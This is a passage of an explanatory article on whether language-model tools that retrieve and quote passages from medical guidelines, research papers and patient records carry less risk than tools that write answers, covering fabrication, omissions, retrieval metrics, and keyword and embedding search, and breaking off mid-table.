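# Language models as tools for finding supporting evidence in medicine, and the argument that this use is low-risk

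## Finding a passage versus writing an answer

A large language model, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what is likely to come next. Clinicians with a question about a patient's care can ask the model to write an answer. They can also ask it to find a passage that answers the question in a guideline, a journal article or the patient's notes, and then read that passage themselves. Some researchers argue that finding text carries much less risk than writing it, because the words come from a real document and a professional reads them before acting.

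A passage-finding tool returns source text for a professional to read, while an answer-writing tool composes new text, with or without citations. A tool's corpus is the collection of texts it searches, and a passage is a stretch of that text, from one line to a few paragraphs, that a search can return.

### One question and three outputs

A junior doctor in a Welsh hospital might ask, "Which blood tests are essential in acute kidney injury?" *SafeLLM* (Ive, Jozsa and colleagues, 2026) gives this as an example of the short questions that doctors on a ward bring to a guideline. Acute kidney injury is an abrupt drop in kidney function, which doctors usually detect from a rise in creatinine, a waste product in the blood.

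A passage-finding tool shows the doctor only the relevant lines of a guideline. For example, the *All Wales Acute Kidney Injury (AKI) Guideline* (Moore, Chugani and colleagues, 2025) includes the line: "Blood tests to include FBC, U&Es, LFTs, Bone Profile, CRP, Bicarbonate (if available)." The abbreviations stand for full blood count, urea and electrolytes, liver function tests and C-reactive protein, a marker of inflammation. The next line adds a venous blood gas, which measures the acidity of the blood. If the tool showed only the first line, it would quote the guideline accurately but omit the blood gas, leaving the doctor with an incomplete list.

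An answer-writing tool with citations might produce this: "Essential tests are a full blood count, urea and electrolytes, liver function tests, a bone profile, CRP, bicarbonate and a venous blood gas", with a link to the guideline after the full stop. This is a good answer, although it omits the guideline's words "if available". Checking it takes some work because, as Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Verifiable by Construction*, citations usually lead to a whole web page, paper or guideline section, and the reader has to search it for the supporting line. That search matters here because the same page of the Welsh guideline also lists a "renal screen" of tests that doctors should request only on senior advice. An answer that wrongly included one of those tests among the essential ones would look just as tidy and carry the same link.

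With no documents to draw on, a model might write, "Check urea and electrolytes, creatinine, full blood count, a blood gas and creatine kinase." The list sounds sensible, but creatine kinase belongs to the Welsh renal screen, and four of the standard tests are missing. Ive and colleagues report a real example of this kind of error. They told a model to act as a junior doctor answering from memory and asked it what imaging to request for suspected pericarditis, an inflammation of the sac around the heart. It recommended an ultrasound scan of the heart but left out the chest X-ray that the hospital's guideline also required.

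Which tests count as "essential" also depends on where the doctor works. Worcestershire Acute Hospitals NHS Trust's *Acute Kidney Injury Care Bundle* (2024) calls for a blood gas only when the injury has reached stage 3, the most severe grade, or when potassium is above 6.0. RCEMLearning's *Basic investigations for AKI patients in the Emergency Department*, a teaching page for emergency doctors, includes a blood gas in its starting list but neither CRP nor a separate bicarbonate. No single answer from memory can be right for all of these doctors. A passage-finding tool can also mislead them if it searches the wrong hospital's guideline, because it will show real lines that do not apply.

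### Why a language model can fabricate

Fabrication means attributing text to a source that does not contain it, or citing a source that does not exist. *A practical risk framework for large language model use in life science* (Sharpton, Davis and Alexiev, 2026) explains why it happens. In training, a language model learns to predict the next word across a very large body of text, and further training steers it towards following instructions and being helpful. Its output is a plausible continuation of whatever the user typed. The same process produces both true and invented statements in the same fluent tone, so readers cannot use tone to tell them apart.

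Cleaner training data would not fix this. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) distinguish things that follow a pattern, such as spelling, from one-off facts, such as a stranger's birthday. They prove, in a simplified setting, that a model that has had only next-word training will get facts wrong at a rate at least roughly equal to the share of training facts that appear exactly once. If a fifth of the birthdays in the data appear once, the model should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong. Worcestershire's potassium threshold is probably much like a birthday in this respect, because one hospital chose the number and few other documents repeat the rule it belongs to.

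Later training removes many such errors, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual way of scoring models makes this harder, because most tests give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a one-in-ten chance of being right therefore scores higher, on average, by guessing. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost every question, and more than three-quarters of its answers were wrong. It still scored slightly higher on accuracy than GPT-5-mini, which declined many questions and made far fewer errors.

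### Retrieval, extraction and RAG

Retrieval means searching a corpus for passages relevant to a question and returning them, usually in ranked order. A system can do this without a language model, as keyword search did for decades.

Extraction means selecting source text and showing it unchanged. Plain retrieval might return the whole of a long section on investigations, and extraction then picks out the two lines about blood tests. In the method that did best on short hospital guidelines in *SafeLLM*, software numbers every line of the guideline, the model replies with line numbers, and ordinary code prints those lines. The model cannot alter a dose this way, but it can still pick the wrong lines.

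Retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, starts with the same search. The system then adds the retrieved passages to the model's input with the question, and the model writes an answer from them. This helps when guidelines have changed since the model was trained, and it gives the model sources to cite. The model still writes by predicting the next word, though, and Sharpton and colleagues note that it can misread a source it has retrieved. In their view, search tools change where checking is needed but do not remove the need for it.

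### The three corpora and the time to search them

The journal literature is the largest body of text that a medical tool might search. The corpus that Kim, Sohn and colleagues (2025) built for *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* includes 23.9 million articles from PubMed, the US government's index of biomedical papers. Studies on the same question often disagree, so a relevant passage from one paper may do little to settle it.

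Guidelines are consensus documents that tell clinicians how to assess and treat a condition. In Britain, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) issues national guidelines, and hospitals write local versions. *Clean & Clear* (Ive, Jozsa and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study by the *SafeLLM* team, explains why doctors mostly use the local version. Local guidelines name the antibiotic that suits the bacteria in the area and list the colleagues to call. They are also shorter. In *SafeLLM*, the guidelines from University College London Hospital averaged 746 words, compared with 5,224 for the NICE documents.

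A patient record contains the letters, test results, drug charts and ward notes about one person. It is private, it grows during an admission, and a later entry can cancel an earlier one. *Harm Reduction Strategies for Thoughtful Use of Large Language Models* (Moëll and Sand Aronsson, 2025) describes a hypothetical case in which a model drafts a discharge summary and lists a medicine as continuing, although a later note in the record had stopped it. The resident skims the draft and signs it, the family doctor keeps prescribing the medicine, and the patient ends up back in hospital.

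The practical difficulty is finding the right text during a shift. Hospital guidelines are typically on an intranet, where a doctor must find the document before reading it. The 2025 study recruited seven junior doctors. The six who worked at the study hospital all needed its guidelines more than once a week, two of them daily, and four of the doctors called the intranet difficult or slow to use. Finding the answers to three set questions took 90 seconds on average by hand and 34 with the team's chatbot. The comparison somewhat favours the chatbot, because the 34 seconds covered typing and waiting for the response, whereas a doctor searching by hand had to read the guideline to find the answer. The saving was also only about a minute, on short guidelines that the researchers had chosen in advance. The possible saving is presumably much larger for a long patient record or the journal literature,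 but so is the amount of text that nobody will check.

### How to count what a tool found and what it missed

Precision is the share of returned passages that are relevant. Recall is the share of relevant passages that the tool returned. Say a corpus holds 8 passages that bear on a question, and a tool returns 10 passages, 6 of which are relevant:

Precision = 6 ÷ 10 = 0.60

Recall = 6 ÷ 8 = 0.75

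The doctor loses some time reading the 4 irrelevant passages. The tool also missed 2 relevant passages, and the doctor cannot tell from the screen that they exist.

The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. For this example it is 2 × 0.60 × 0.75 ÷ (0.60 + 0.75), or 0.67. Researchers like to rank systems by F1, but it is a poor guide to safety. If a question has 10 relevant passages and the tool returns 8 passages, 6 of them relevant, precision is 0.75 and recall is 0.60. F1 is still 0.67, but the doctor has missed 4 relevant passages instead of 2.

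A tool can achieve perfect recall by returning the entire guideline. On questions about a hot, swollen joint, the chatbot in *Clean & Clear* had a recall of 1.00 and a precision of 0.10, so about nine in ten of the lines it showed were irrelevant. Ive and colleagues consider low precision tolerable because doctors can filter the lines themselves. That is plausible for the guidelines in their study, which averaged 47 lines, but much less plausible for the NICE documents in *SafeLLM*, which averaged 881.

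Another drawback of recall is that someone must first mark every relevant passage in the corpus. A doctor can do that for a short guideline, but nobody can do it for 23.9 million articles, so tests on large corpora rely on measures that need only the returned passages and a list of what a good answer must contain.

Precision at k is the share of the first k results that are relevant. If 4 of the first 5 passages are relevant, precision at 5 is 0.80. The miss rate is the share of queries for which the tool returned no relevant passage. Coverage is the share of essential facts that at least one returned passage supports. The Welsh guideline lines contain seven such facts, one for each test. Ten passages that all recommended only urea and electrolytes would score 1.00 for precision and 0.14 for coverage, because they would omit the other six tests.

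Kim and colleagues applied these measures to a standard medical search set-up. They took 200 questions, half from patients and half in the style of US medical licensing exams, and assembled 1,924 facts that adequate answers had to include. Medical students then compared the top 16 passages for each question with those facts. Precision at 16 was 21.8%, or about three and a half useful passages per question. The miss rate was 31%. Coverage was 40.7%, even though a passage that only partly supported a fact counted towards it. The test was hard because the corpus held nearly 30 million passages from Wikipedia alongside the medical sources, and the search program received each question without rewording. Searching two dozen hospital guidelines is easier, so these percentages do not apply to a tool that does that.

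### Tools that do both

Many products that people treat as search engines for medical evidence, such as the commercial system OpenEvidence, write answers. A research example is the RAG system in *Grounding Large Language Models in Clinical Evidence* (Lewis et al., 2025). Its instructions give the model the job of "answering clinical questions" strictly from the NICE guideline text that the search supplies, so the clinician reads the model's account of NICE. The paper's subtitle nevertheless presents it as a system for "querying" the guidelines.

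Other tools put generated and extracted text on the same screen. *ClinicBot* (2026) describes a guideline chatbot that gives a concise answer above the supporting evidence, which includes next steps extracted from the guideline. In the published demonstration, the answer begins, "FPG of 130 mg/dL indicates impaired fasting glucose (prediabetes)." FPG is fasting plasma glucose, a blood sugar measurement. The sentence is wrong because the American Diabetes Association's criteria put impaired fasting glucose at 100 to 125 mg/dL, and 126 or above is in the range for diabetes. A clinician would have to read down to the threshold in the source table to catch the error.

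Placing a real quotation beside each sentence makes writing an answer more like finding a passage, but the quotation may not support everything the sentence says. When Zhang and colleagues instructed models to do this, Claude Opus 5 supplied a word-for-word quotation for 98.0% of its claims. The quotations, read alone, fully supported only 37.1% of the claims.

Tools built to find passages tend to end up writing text as well. The chatbot in *Clean & Clear* could return only lines from the hospital's guidelines, but its sample outputs open with "Please follow the steps below", which turns a set of extracts into an instruction. The doctors who tried it also wanted to know why the model had picked those lines, so the researchers tested a related model that wrote out its reasoning before naming the lines. Two assessors rated 18 of these explanations. They judged 72% very good and found minor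 flaws in most of the rest and a major flaw in one.

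## Why finding passages is argued to carry less risk

The argument for keeping a model to finding text has five premises, though its supporters seldom set them out together:

1. The text on the screen is real, so nothing in it is fabricated.
2. A wrong passage is easy to spot.
3. A professional reads the passage before acting on it.
4. Judgement and responsibility stay with that professional.
5. If the tool fails, the clinician is no worse off than without it.

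### Who makes these claims

Engineers can design the software to guarantee that the text is real. Yeung, in *Deterministic Quoting*, describes how a team at Invetech, a company that designs medical devices, did this. Their method works like the line-numbering of Ive and colleagues, except that the model picks labelled paragraphs, and the code also discards any quotation the model typed itself. In a small test of 60 cases, every quotation matched its source word for word. Ahsan, McInerney and colleagues (2023), in *Retrieving Evidence from EHRs with LLMs*, similarly call an older kind of search program incapable of fabricating, because it only copies sentences out of a patient's electronic health record (EHR).

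Quoting the source text protects against errors as small as one word. In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, ten physicians commented on summaries that a language model had written from patients' charts. One summary described a patient's aortic stenosis, a narrowing of a heart valve, as "severe" when the correct word was "moderate", which could have led a doctor to the wrong treatment. A tool that prints lines from the notes cannot make that substitution, but it can still reproduce errors in its copy of the document. Ive and colleagues used character-recognition software to convert guideline PDFs for their first chatbot, and then had to correct the software's mistakes by hand.

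It is harder to find a source that says a wrong passage is easy to spot. Ive and colleagues come closest when they argue that experts can filter out extra lines shown beside the right ones. Their paper also contains an example of a harder case, in which the wrong line appears alone. The sample prompt asks how to define a hypertensive emergency and supplies five guideline lines, numbered from 0. Line 0 gives the definition, which is blood pressure above 180/120 with new or worsening organ damage. The sample reply is "1", but line 1 defines hypertensive urgency, which is severe high blood pressure without organ damage. This is probably a counting error, but a tool that made it would show a genuine guideline line that answers a related question. A doctor who knew both terms would notice the error but would have had little reason to ask the question.

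Fabricated statements can take much more work to catch than irrelevant quotations. One model that Ahsan and colleagues tested generated the claim that a patient was taking many medicines that can cause small vessel disease, a disorder of the brain's small blood vessels. A radiologist had to read through the patient's note to confirm that it mentioned no such medicine. If the model had instead copied an irrelevant sentence from the note, the radiologist could have dismissed it on reading it.

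Rules requiring a professional to read the output are easy to find. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) sorts medical uses of models that grade other models' output into risk tiers. It requires human verification before clinical use when a system summarises a record for a clinician or extracts laboratory results and medication lists. Moëll and Sand Aronsson also require verification. These rules don't show that clinicians actually read the text attentively enough to notice errors, which the argument depends on.

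*Artificial intelligence-driven clinical guideline recommendations in maternal care* states that "final decisions must remain with specialists" because language models cannot fully interpret a patient's circumstances. Responsibility is less settled, and Moëll and Sand Aronsson point out that there is little legal precedent for dividing blame when a model contributes to a mistake. Even a clear rule would mainly decide who is responsible after harm occurs, and would make harm less likely only if it led clinicians to check more carefully.

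The argument depends on a mostly unstated premise that a clinician is no worse off when the tool fails. Ive and colleagues come close to stating it when they describe a "worst-case scenario" in which a vague question makes the chatbot return a longer stretch of the guideline. That outcome is harmless, but the worst case for a search tool is that it leaves out the line that matters. Moëll and Sand Aronsson write that health workers without a language model use search engines, websites and internal documents, which is probably slower but may be more accurate. A clinician who would have found the passage that way, but stops looking because the tool returned something, is worse off.

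Most of these papers do not call the role low-risk. Ive and colleagues call extraction "a safer approach", which leaves open how safe it or the alternative is. Moëll and Sand Aronsson apply "low-risk use case" to an administrative email about a scheduling policy. In their example of a researcher using a model to start a literature review, they expect the researcher to search the databases separately and appraise the original papers in full. The MedJUDGE review places literature summarising in its low-risk tier, because errors affect only research, but places extraction from patient records in the moderate tier.

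Bateni and Abdolali (2026), in *Language Models as Interfaces, Not Oracles*, make a similar argument about diagnosing appendicitis in children. Their language model only turns a clinical note into a table of findings, and a separate statistical program uses the table to estimate the risk of appendicitis. They rate the danger of fabrication as high for a language model alone, moderate for RAG and low for their own design. Their system does not find passages, and the ratings describe types of design rather than measured error rates.

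### Counting the errors that reach a patient

The premises all bear on how much harm a tool can be expected to do. A simple model of it is:

Expected harm = sum over error types of (frequency × chance of escaping review × severity)

Frequency is how often an error occurs, the chance of escaping review is the share of errors the reader misses, and severity is the harm each missed error does. Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, found a rate of 1.47% for fabrications and 3.45% for omissions in models that summarise medical consultations, and proposed a way to judge the harm of each. Moëll and Sand Aronsson score the risks of medical language models from 0 to 10, weighting prevalence and severity equally. Their scale has no separate term for escaping review, which is where a passage-finding tool is supposed to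 have its advantage.

In an example with invented numbers, two tools use the same search to answer 1,000 questions, and every undetected error does the same amount of harm.

| Tool | Error | Number | Share caught | Number that escape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer-writing | Search misses the key passage | 80 | 10% | 72 |
| Answer-writing | Unsupported statement | 50 | 50% | 25 |
| **Answer-writing** | **Total** | | | **97** |
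| Passage-finding | Search misses the key passage | 80 | 10% | 72 |
| Passage-finding | Irrelevant passage | 200 | 95% | 10 |
| **Passage-finding** | **Total** | | | **82** |

The passage-finding tool makes more errors but does less harm, because readers catch nearly all of its irrelevant passages. Its advantage is modest, with 15 fewer escaped errors than the other tool. Misses common to both tools account for 72 of its 82 escaped errors, so reducing misses from 80 to 60 would prevent 18 escaped errors, more than choosing this tool over the other does. The advantage also depends heavily on wrong passages being easy to spot. If readers overlooked more than one irrelevant passage in eight, instead of one in twenty, the passage-finding tool would be the worse of the two.

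These frequencies are plausible. In *A Self-Controlled Benchmark of Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Large Language Models*, the search had a recall of 92% within its first five results, so it missed about 8%. Giving the models those results reduced fabricated content in their answers from 42% to 4%, as scored by an automated judge. *Evaluating Retrieval Augmented Generation-enhanced Large Language Models for Question Answering* tested several models on German guidelines for diseases of the brain's blood vessels and identified failure to retrieve the relevant text as the main reason for wrong answers.

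When a search fails, an answer-writing tool can make up for it by answering from what the model learned in training, which a passage-finding tool cannot do. If the answer-writing tool correctly filled half of the 72 escaped gaps, 36 would remain, its total would fall to 61, and the ranking would reverse. Correctly filling about a fifth of the gaps would make the two tools' totals equal.

Whether a model can do this depends on the model and the fact. In the self-controlled benchmark, access to the guidelines improved the accuracy of weaker models most. The gain for strong models was small or not statistically significant, which suggests that they already knew much of the content. But on the German guidelines, GPT-4o-mini, a small and now dated model, answered only 20.0% of questions correctly without the text and 57.6% with it. Memory will help least with local rules, such as Worcestershire's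 potassium threshold.

The example also assumes that readers notice 10% of misses with either tool, which may be unfair to the passage-finding tool. When a search fails completely, its user sees a few unrelated lines and knows that the question is still open, whereas an answer-writing tool may produce a fluent paragraph anyway. If readers of passages noticed more than about 36% of misses, the passage-finding tool would again come out ahead, even against an answer-writing tool that filled half its gaps from memory. Partial misses are harder to notice in either format, because a list of six blood tests looks complete even when there should be seven.

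### Omissions leave nothing to review

The most serious objection is that the tool may omit relevant lines, which even a careful reader of its output cannot see. Reiter (2026), in *dont ignore omissions*, argues that omissions are extremely important in health, that researchers who build text-generating systems largely ignore them, and that they are harder to detect than fabrications. Finding an omission takes expert knowledge, because somebody has to decide what the text needed to contain and then check for it. In the study of chart summaries, physicians who found a summary inaccurate complained of missing or confusing information more often than of fabrication.

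Evidence on how well people detect omissions only partly supports Reiter. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) collects the published figures. In one study, physicians reviewing text with planted errors caught roughly a quarter to a third of the omissions and a similar share of the objective errors. In another, clinicians who had the source document alongside found 50.4% of omissions. People using a search tool would probably find fewer, because they usually won't have read the whole guideline.

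Supporters can point out that answer-writing tools also omit things, and the worked example accounts for this in the search by giving both tools the same 80 misses. Extraction can then lose more, because the model must choose lines from what the search found. Ive and colleagues told their line-selecting model to include any line it was unsure about. Clinicians found that a stricter method, which kept only the smallest sufficient set of sentences, left out important details more often.

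Another reply is that a tool can list possible omissions for a person to check. *OmitEHR* (2026) describes a tool that compares a summary of a hospital stay with the patient's record and lists what the summary may have left out. Two board-certified clinicians reviewed its ten top-ranked suggestions for each of 25 summaries. On average, at least one clinician confirmed 5.64 of the ten as real omissions, compared with 3.32 for a rival method that used a language model as judge. Both clinicians confirmed only 2.84, so what counts as an omission is partly a matter of opinion. The approach suits a single patient's record, which a program can read in full, much better than it suits the journal literature. In either case, the list can itself be incomplete.

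### True sentences that mislead

A tool can also mislead with accurate quotations. The software developer Simon Willison, commenting on Yeung's method, noted that the model may still "pick misleading quotes" (Willison, 2024). Yeung acknowledges that it can choose irrelevant ones, and in the same small test 8% of the quotations were not relevant to the question.

Conditions are especially easy to lose. Ive and colleagues print a sample answer from their chatbot about glyceryl trinitrate, a drug that lowers blood pressure, for a patient with a hypertensive emergency. The answer gives an infusion rate of 1 to 10 mg an hour, and its next line recommends starting at 1 to 3. A tool that returned only the first line would be quoting accurately, but a junior doctor could then start at 10. The same answer introduces its blood pressure targets with "Unless there is an aortic dissection", a tear in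 the wall of the body's main artery. Without those words, the targets would appear to apply to patients with a dissection, whom the guideline excludes.

Showing more of the surrounding text reduces this danger, and extracts sometimes reveal that the reader is searching for the wrong condition. One of the radiologists working with Ahsan and colleagues searched a record for evidence of demyelination, a loss of the insulating layer around nerve fibres. The old search program returned lines from a pathology report that made demyelination less likely and pointed to a glioma, a type of brain tumour. The radiologist preferred these extracts to the language models' output because they helped to rule out the suspected diagnosis. The models had been told to extract signs of the condition in question, an instruction poorly suited to finding evidence of a different one.

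This made the extracts slower to read. The radiologists generally preferred the models' summaries, because the extracts often buried a useful sentence among irrelevant ones. One set of extracts listed a flu vaccination, an allergy and some administrative headings before mentioning the patient's heart disease. Including enough context to prevent a misleading quotation can make the relevant line harder to find.

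### The wrong source for the patient

Real text can be out of date or unsuitable for the patient. The maternal care paper warns that output grounded in guidelines may still not apply to an individual case. The usual reply to the problem of outdated text is that a hospital can replace a document in the corpus without retraining the model, as the German guideline study points out, though someone still has to replace it. In a patient record, a later note can cancel an earlier one, but there may be no outdated document to remove, so the tool has to return both notes.

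Ive and colleagues argue that treatment for many urgent conditions, such as high potassium, follows standard protocols regardless of the patient's other illnesses. Where treatment has to change, for example in chronic kidney disease, the same guideline usually has a section about it. This is a reasonable defence of searching guidelines for emergencies, but it requires the tool to find that section even when the doctor's question doesn't mention the patient's kidneys.

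### Whether checking saves any work

If a clinician must verify everything, this may take as long as an ordinary search. *Verifiable Summarization of Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models* describes a study that timed physicians as they answered questions about patients with the help of chart summaries. The summaries did not save a statistically significant amount of time. All the physicians nevertheless said they were likely to use such a tool, and 87.5% thought it would make them faster. Some had disregarded the summaries after noticing small inaccuracies. The paper suggests that a questionnaire underestimates the benefit, because doctors are interrupted and return to a chart many times. That may be so, but the results also show that clinicians' impressions of how much time a tool saves are weak evidence that it saves time.

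Yeung regards the burden of checking as a reason not to rely on it at all, because users cannot be expected to verify everything independently and mistakes will follow. Quotations that are guaranteed to be real save the reader from opening the source to see whether the words are there, though the reader still has to decide whether the quotation answers the question. Ordinary citations leave both checks to the reader. They can also discourage checking, because readers often take the mere presence of a citation as proof, according to research cited by Zhang and colleagues.

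The general theory behind this reply comes from *In Search of Verifiability*. Fok and Weld (2023) argue there that explanations from AI systems rarely improve people's decisions because an explanation helps only to the extent that it lets a person verify the system's recommendation. An account of how the system reasoned, such as a list of the factors it weighed most heavily, usually does not make this verification possible.

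Fok and Weld count a result as a success only if the person and the system together do better than either would alone, which they call complementary performance. They tabulated 29 published experiments, on subjects from house prices to the treatment of sepsis. In five of them, the explanation allowed people to check the answer, and all five achieved complementary performance. In the other 24, the explanation did not allow this, and only three achieved complementary performance. In those three, people did as well with only the system's recommendation and its confidence score. However, Fok and Weld classified the explanations themselves, in experiments whose results they already knew.

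Mazes illustrate the theory. Finding a route through a maze is slow, but a person can quickly trace a route that a system has drawn and see whether it crosses a wall. Quoted text can work in the same way. If the question is where Albert Einstein was born, a sentence from a trusted source naming Ulm is enough to verify the answer. Fok and Weld give this kind of factual question as a rare case in which highlighted text is sufficient. It is not sufficient in their other example, a film review that begins by praising the special effects and ends in disappointment, because a system could highlight the praise and wrongly conclude that the review is positive.

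Clinical questions can be of either kind. "What is the starting dose?" is like the question about Einstein, if the guideline is the right one. "Does this patient's record suggest heart failure?" is closer to the film review, because the answer depends on weighing everything in the record.

The mazes also show why omissions are hard to check for. A valid route confirms that a maze has a solution, but a drawn route that crosses a wall does not prove that it has none. Fok and Weld then consider a maze with three exits, in which the system must say which is nearest. They predict that drawing the route to its chosen exit would not help, because the person would still have to work out the routes to the other two. Similarly, a guideline passage can confirm that a blood test is on the list, but not that no other test belongs there.

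Their arithmetic can also be used to test the premise that a failed tool leaves the clinician no worse off. Fok and Weld imagine a person who is right 80% of the time alone, helped by a system that is right only 10% of the time. If the person can always tell when the system is right, and otherwise works alone, the pair is right 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.80 = 82% of the time, so even a very unreliable tool does no harm when checking is perfect.

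Checking is rarely perfect. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a tool finds the right passage 70% of the time and a doctor searching by hand finds it 80% of the time. With perfect checking, the doctor using the tool succeeds 0.70 + 0.30 × 0.80 = 94% of the time. If the doctor accepts 70% of the tool's failures without noticing, only 30% of those failures lead to a search by hand, and the success rate falls to 0.70 + 0.30 × 0.30 × 0.80 = 77%, which is worse than having no tool. The tool stops helping when the doctor accepts about 58% of its failures. The physicians in the planted-error study missed between two-thirds and three-quarters of the errors, although they were reviewing text, not search results. If the tool is at least as good as the doctor's own search, even careless checking leaves the doctor no worse off on average than searching by hand, so the premise becomes safer as search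 improves.

### The evidence each premise needs

| Premise | Evidence that tests it |
|---|---|
| The text is real | Audits that compare each quotation with its source, word for word |
| A wrong passage is easy to spot | Experiments that plant wrong or incomplete passages and count how many clinicians notice |
| A professional reads it before acting | Records of what clinicians open and check at work, and trials of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output with too little checking |
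| Judgement and responsibility stay with the professional | Law and professional rules, including the US test of whether a clinician can independently review the basis for a recommendation |
| A failure leaves the clinician no worse off | Trials against clinicians who search without the tool |

Benchmarks in which experts have marked the relevant passages measure how often a tool misses one, but not whether a clinician would have found it without the tool. Clinicians' ratings can show whether passages are relevant and complete, but only if the raters check the source documents as well as the tool's output. To learn whether tools that find passages are safer than tools that write answers, researchers have to give clinicians both kinds, with the same questions and documents, and count the errors that carry through to their decisions.

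## How a system finds and displays passages

A passage-finding tool usually splits documents into passages, indexes them, runs a first search, reorders the results, selects the text to show and displays it. A relevant line can be lost at any step, and the losses compound. If the first search, the reordering and the selection each kept 95% of the relevant lines, the doctor would see only about 86% of them.

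### Splitting documents into passages

Search programs usually compare a question with passages instead of whole documents, because a long guideline covers too many subjects for a single comparison to mean much. *Grounding Large Language Models in Clinical Evidence* describes a system that searched 300 NICE guidelines averaging 9,611 words. Its software split the guidelines at their main headings, then divided any section longer than 600 tokens. Tokens are the words and word fragments that a model reads. Where the software divided a long section, it repeated 50 tokens on both sides of the cut so that nearby sentences kept some context. It also merged pieces shorter than 200 tokens with their neighbours. This produced 10,195 passages.

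A badly placed cut between passages can separate a recommendation from its condition. If a guideline lists three drugs under the heading "Do not prescribe", the list looks like a recommendation without it. *ACL-Verbatim* (Recski, Tóth and colleagues, 2026) describes a search tool for research papers that reduces this danger by putting the section and subsection titles at the top of every passage. The tool also keeps each table whole, because a row reading "6.5 | 10 ml" can't be understood without its column headings.

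Tables and flowcharts are difficult to handle even when they aren't split up. Ive and colleagues left them out of their study. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, transcribe every figure and table into text, which made them searchable but also put model-written text into the corpus. A quotation from a transcribed table can therefore match the stored text exactly but differ from the original guideline.

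### Keyword search with BM25

BM25 is a formula that scores a passage by the question's words it contains. The index behind it records which passages contain each word, so the program never has to read the whole corpus. The score is:

Score = sum over the question's words of IDF × f × (k₁ + 1) ÷ (f + k₁ × (1 − b + b × L ÷ A))

IDF = ln((N − n + 0.5) ÷ (n + 0.5) + 1)

Here f is the number of times the word occurs in the passage, L is the passage's length and A is the average passage length. N is the number of passages in the corpus, and n is the number that contain the word. IDF, or inverse document frequency, gives rare words more weight. The setting k₁ limits how much repetition adds to the score, and b controls the penalty for long passages.

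Suppose a doctor types "hyperkalaemia treatment" into a tool with 1,000 passages. Hyperkalaemia means high potassium. The word appears in 10 passages, which gives it an IDF of 4.56, while "treatment" appears in 400 and has an IDF of 0.92. With k₁ at 1.5 and b at 0.75, four passages score as follows:

| Passage | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Average length, "hyperkalaemia" twice | 4.56 × 5 ÷ 3.5 | 6.51 |
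| Twice the average length, "hyperkalaemia" twice | 4.56 × 5 ÷ 4.625 | 4.93 |
| Average length, "treatment" three times | 0.92 × 7.5 ÷ 4.5 | 1.53 |
| "Give calcium gluconate if potassium is above 6.5" | No shared words | 0 |

The doctor may need the last passage, but BM25 cannot find it because it shares no word with the question. A search for the drug name "furosemide" finds the few passages that contain that rare word, but misses an older document that spells it "frusemide" or one that uses a brand name instead.

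Search systems also handle negation poorly, so a note containing "no evidence of heart failure" scores well in a search for "heart failure". The NICE system removed very common words before building its keyword index, and standard lists of such words often include "no" and "not".

### Searching by meaning with embeddings

An embedding model turns a text into a list of numbers, called a vector, in such a way that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. The models tested on the NICE guidelines produced between 1,024 and 3,072 numbers per passage. Software stores these vectors as the index, converts each question in the same way, and looks for the closest passages. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity:

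Cosine similarity = (a · b) ÷ (|a| × |b|)

The top line multiplies the two vectors number by number and adds the results. The bottom line multiplies their lengths, and dividing by it means that only their direction matters. In an invented example, the question "How do I treat high potassium?" might become the vector (4, 3, 0), which has a length of 5.

| Passage | Vector | Calculation | Similarity |
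|---|---|---|---|
| Treating hyperkalaemia | (3, 4, 0) | 24 ÷ (5 × 5) | 0.96 |
| Treating low potassium | (4, 4, 2) | 28 ÷ (5 × 6) | 0.93 |
| Hormone treatment for menopause | (0, 7, 24) | 21 ÷ (5 × 25) | 0.17 |

Embedding search can match a question to a passage that shares none of its words, which solves the synonym problem. But when the question is about treating high potassium, the passage on low potassium ranks a close second because it covers nearly the same subject, even though the treatment is the opposite. Drug names can be confused in the same way. Embedding models break unfamiliar words into fragments, so they may place hydralazine, which lowers blood pressure, close to hydroxyzine, an antihistamine.

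Embedding models represent a paper reporting "no association" between a blood marker and a disease much like one reporting an association. Sahoo, Sasidharan and colleagues (2026), in *Negation is Not Semantic*, met this problem when they searched for papers that contradict a given claim. They scored each design by mean reciprocal rank, which averages 1 for a search whose first right result is in first place, ½ for second place, and so on. An elaborate embedding-based design scored 0.023 on contradictions, about what it would score if the first right paper always came 43rd. A simpler design scored 0.750. It used BM25 to fetch 1,000 papers, kept the sentences that contained one of 23 negation phrases, such as "no evidence of", and had a small language model check whether each sentence contradicted the claim.

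Similarity also doesn't measure whether a recommendation applies. The NICE paper's example of a good match uses a question about dissolving a clot in a patient who has had symptoms for the past month. The matching recommendation has a similarity of 0.95 but covers only symptoms lasting less than 14 days. The answer to the question is therefore no, but a doctor who skimmed the passage because it came first could easily take it for a yes.

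### Merging and reranking

Since keyword search and embeddings fail on different questions, many systems run both and merge the two lists. Reciprocal rank fusion gives each passage a score of 1 ÷ (k + rank) from each list and adds the scores, sometimes weighting each list. With k at 60, a common setting, a passage ranked 1st by one method and 30th by the other scores 1/61 + 1/90, or 0.028. A passage ranked 4th by both scores 0.031, so it ranks higher.

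A reranker then rescores a shortlist of passages. An embedding model processes each passage before anyone has asked a question, so it cannot take the question into account. A cross-encoder, the usual kind of reranker, processes the question and the passage together and gives the pair a relevance score. This is more accurate than comparing embeddings but too slow to run on a whole corpus.

*Evaluating Biomedical Reranking for LLM-Based Question Answering over Longitudinal Clinical Notes* (2026) describes a typical set-up for searching patient records. Each search method supplies up to 30 passages, and MedCPT, a cross-encoder trained on 255 million clicks from PubMed's search logs, keeps the ten it ranks highest. The question and passage together cannot exceed 512 tokens. The software cuts off the end of any passage that does not fit, so a vital line there has no effect on the passage's ranking.

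The NICE team measured what each step added by running 7,901 questions against its 10,195 passages:

| Method | Right passage came first | Right passage in first ten |
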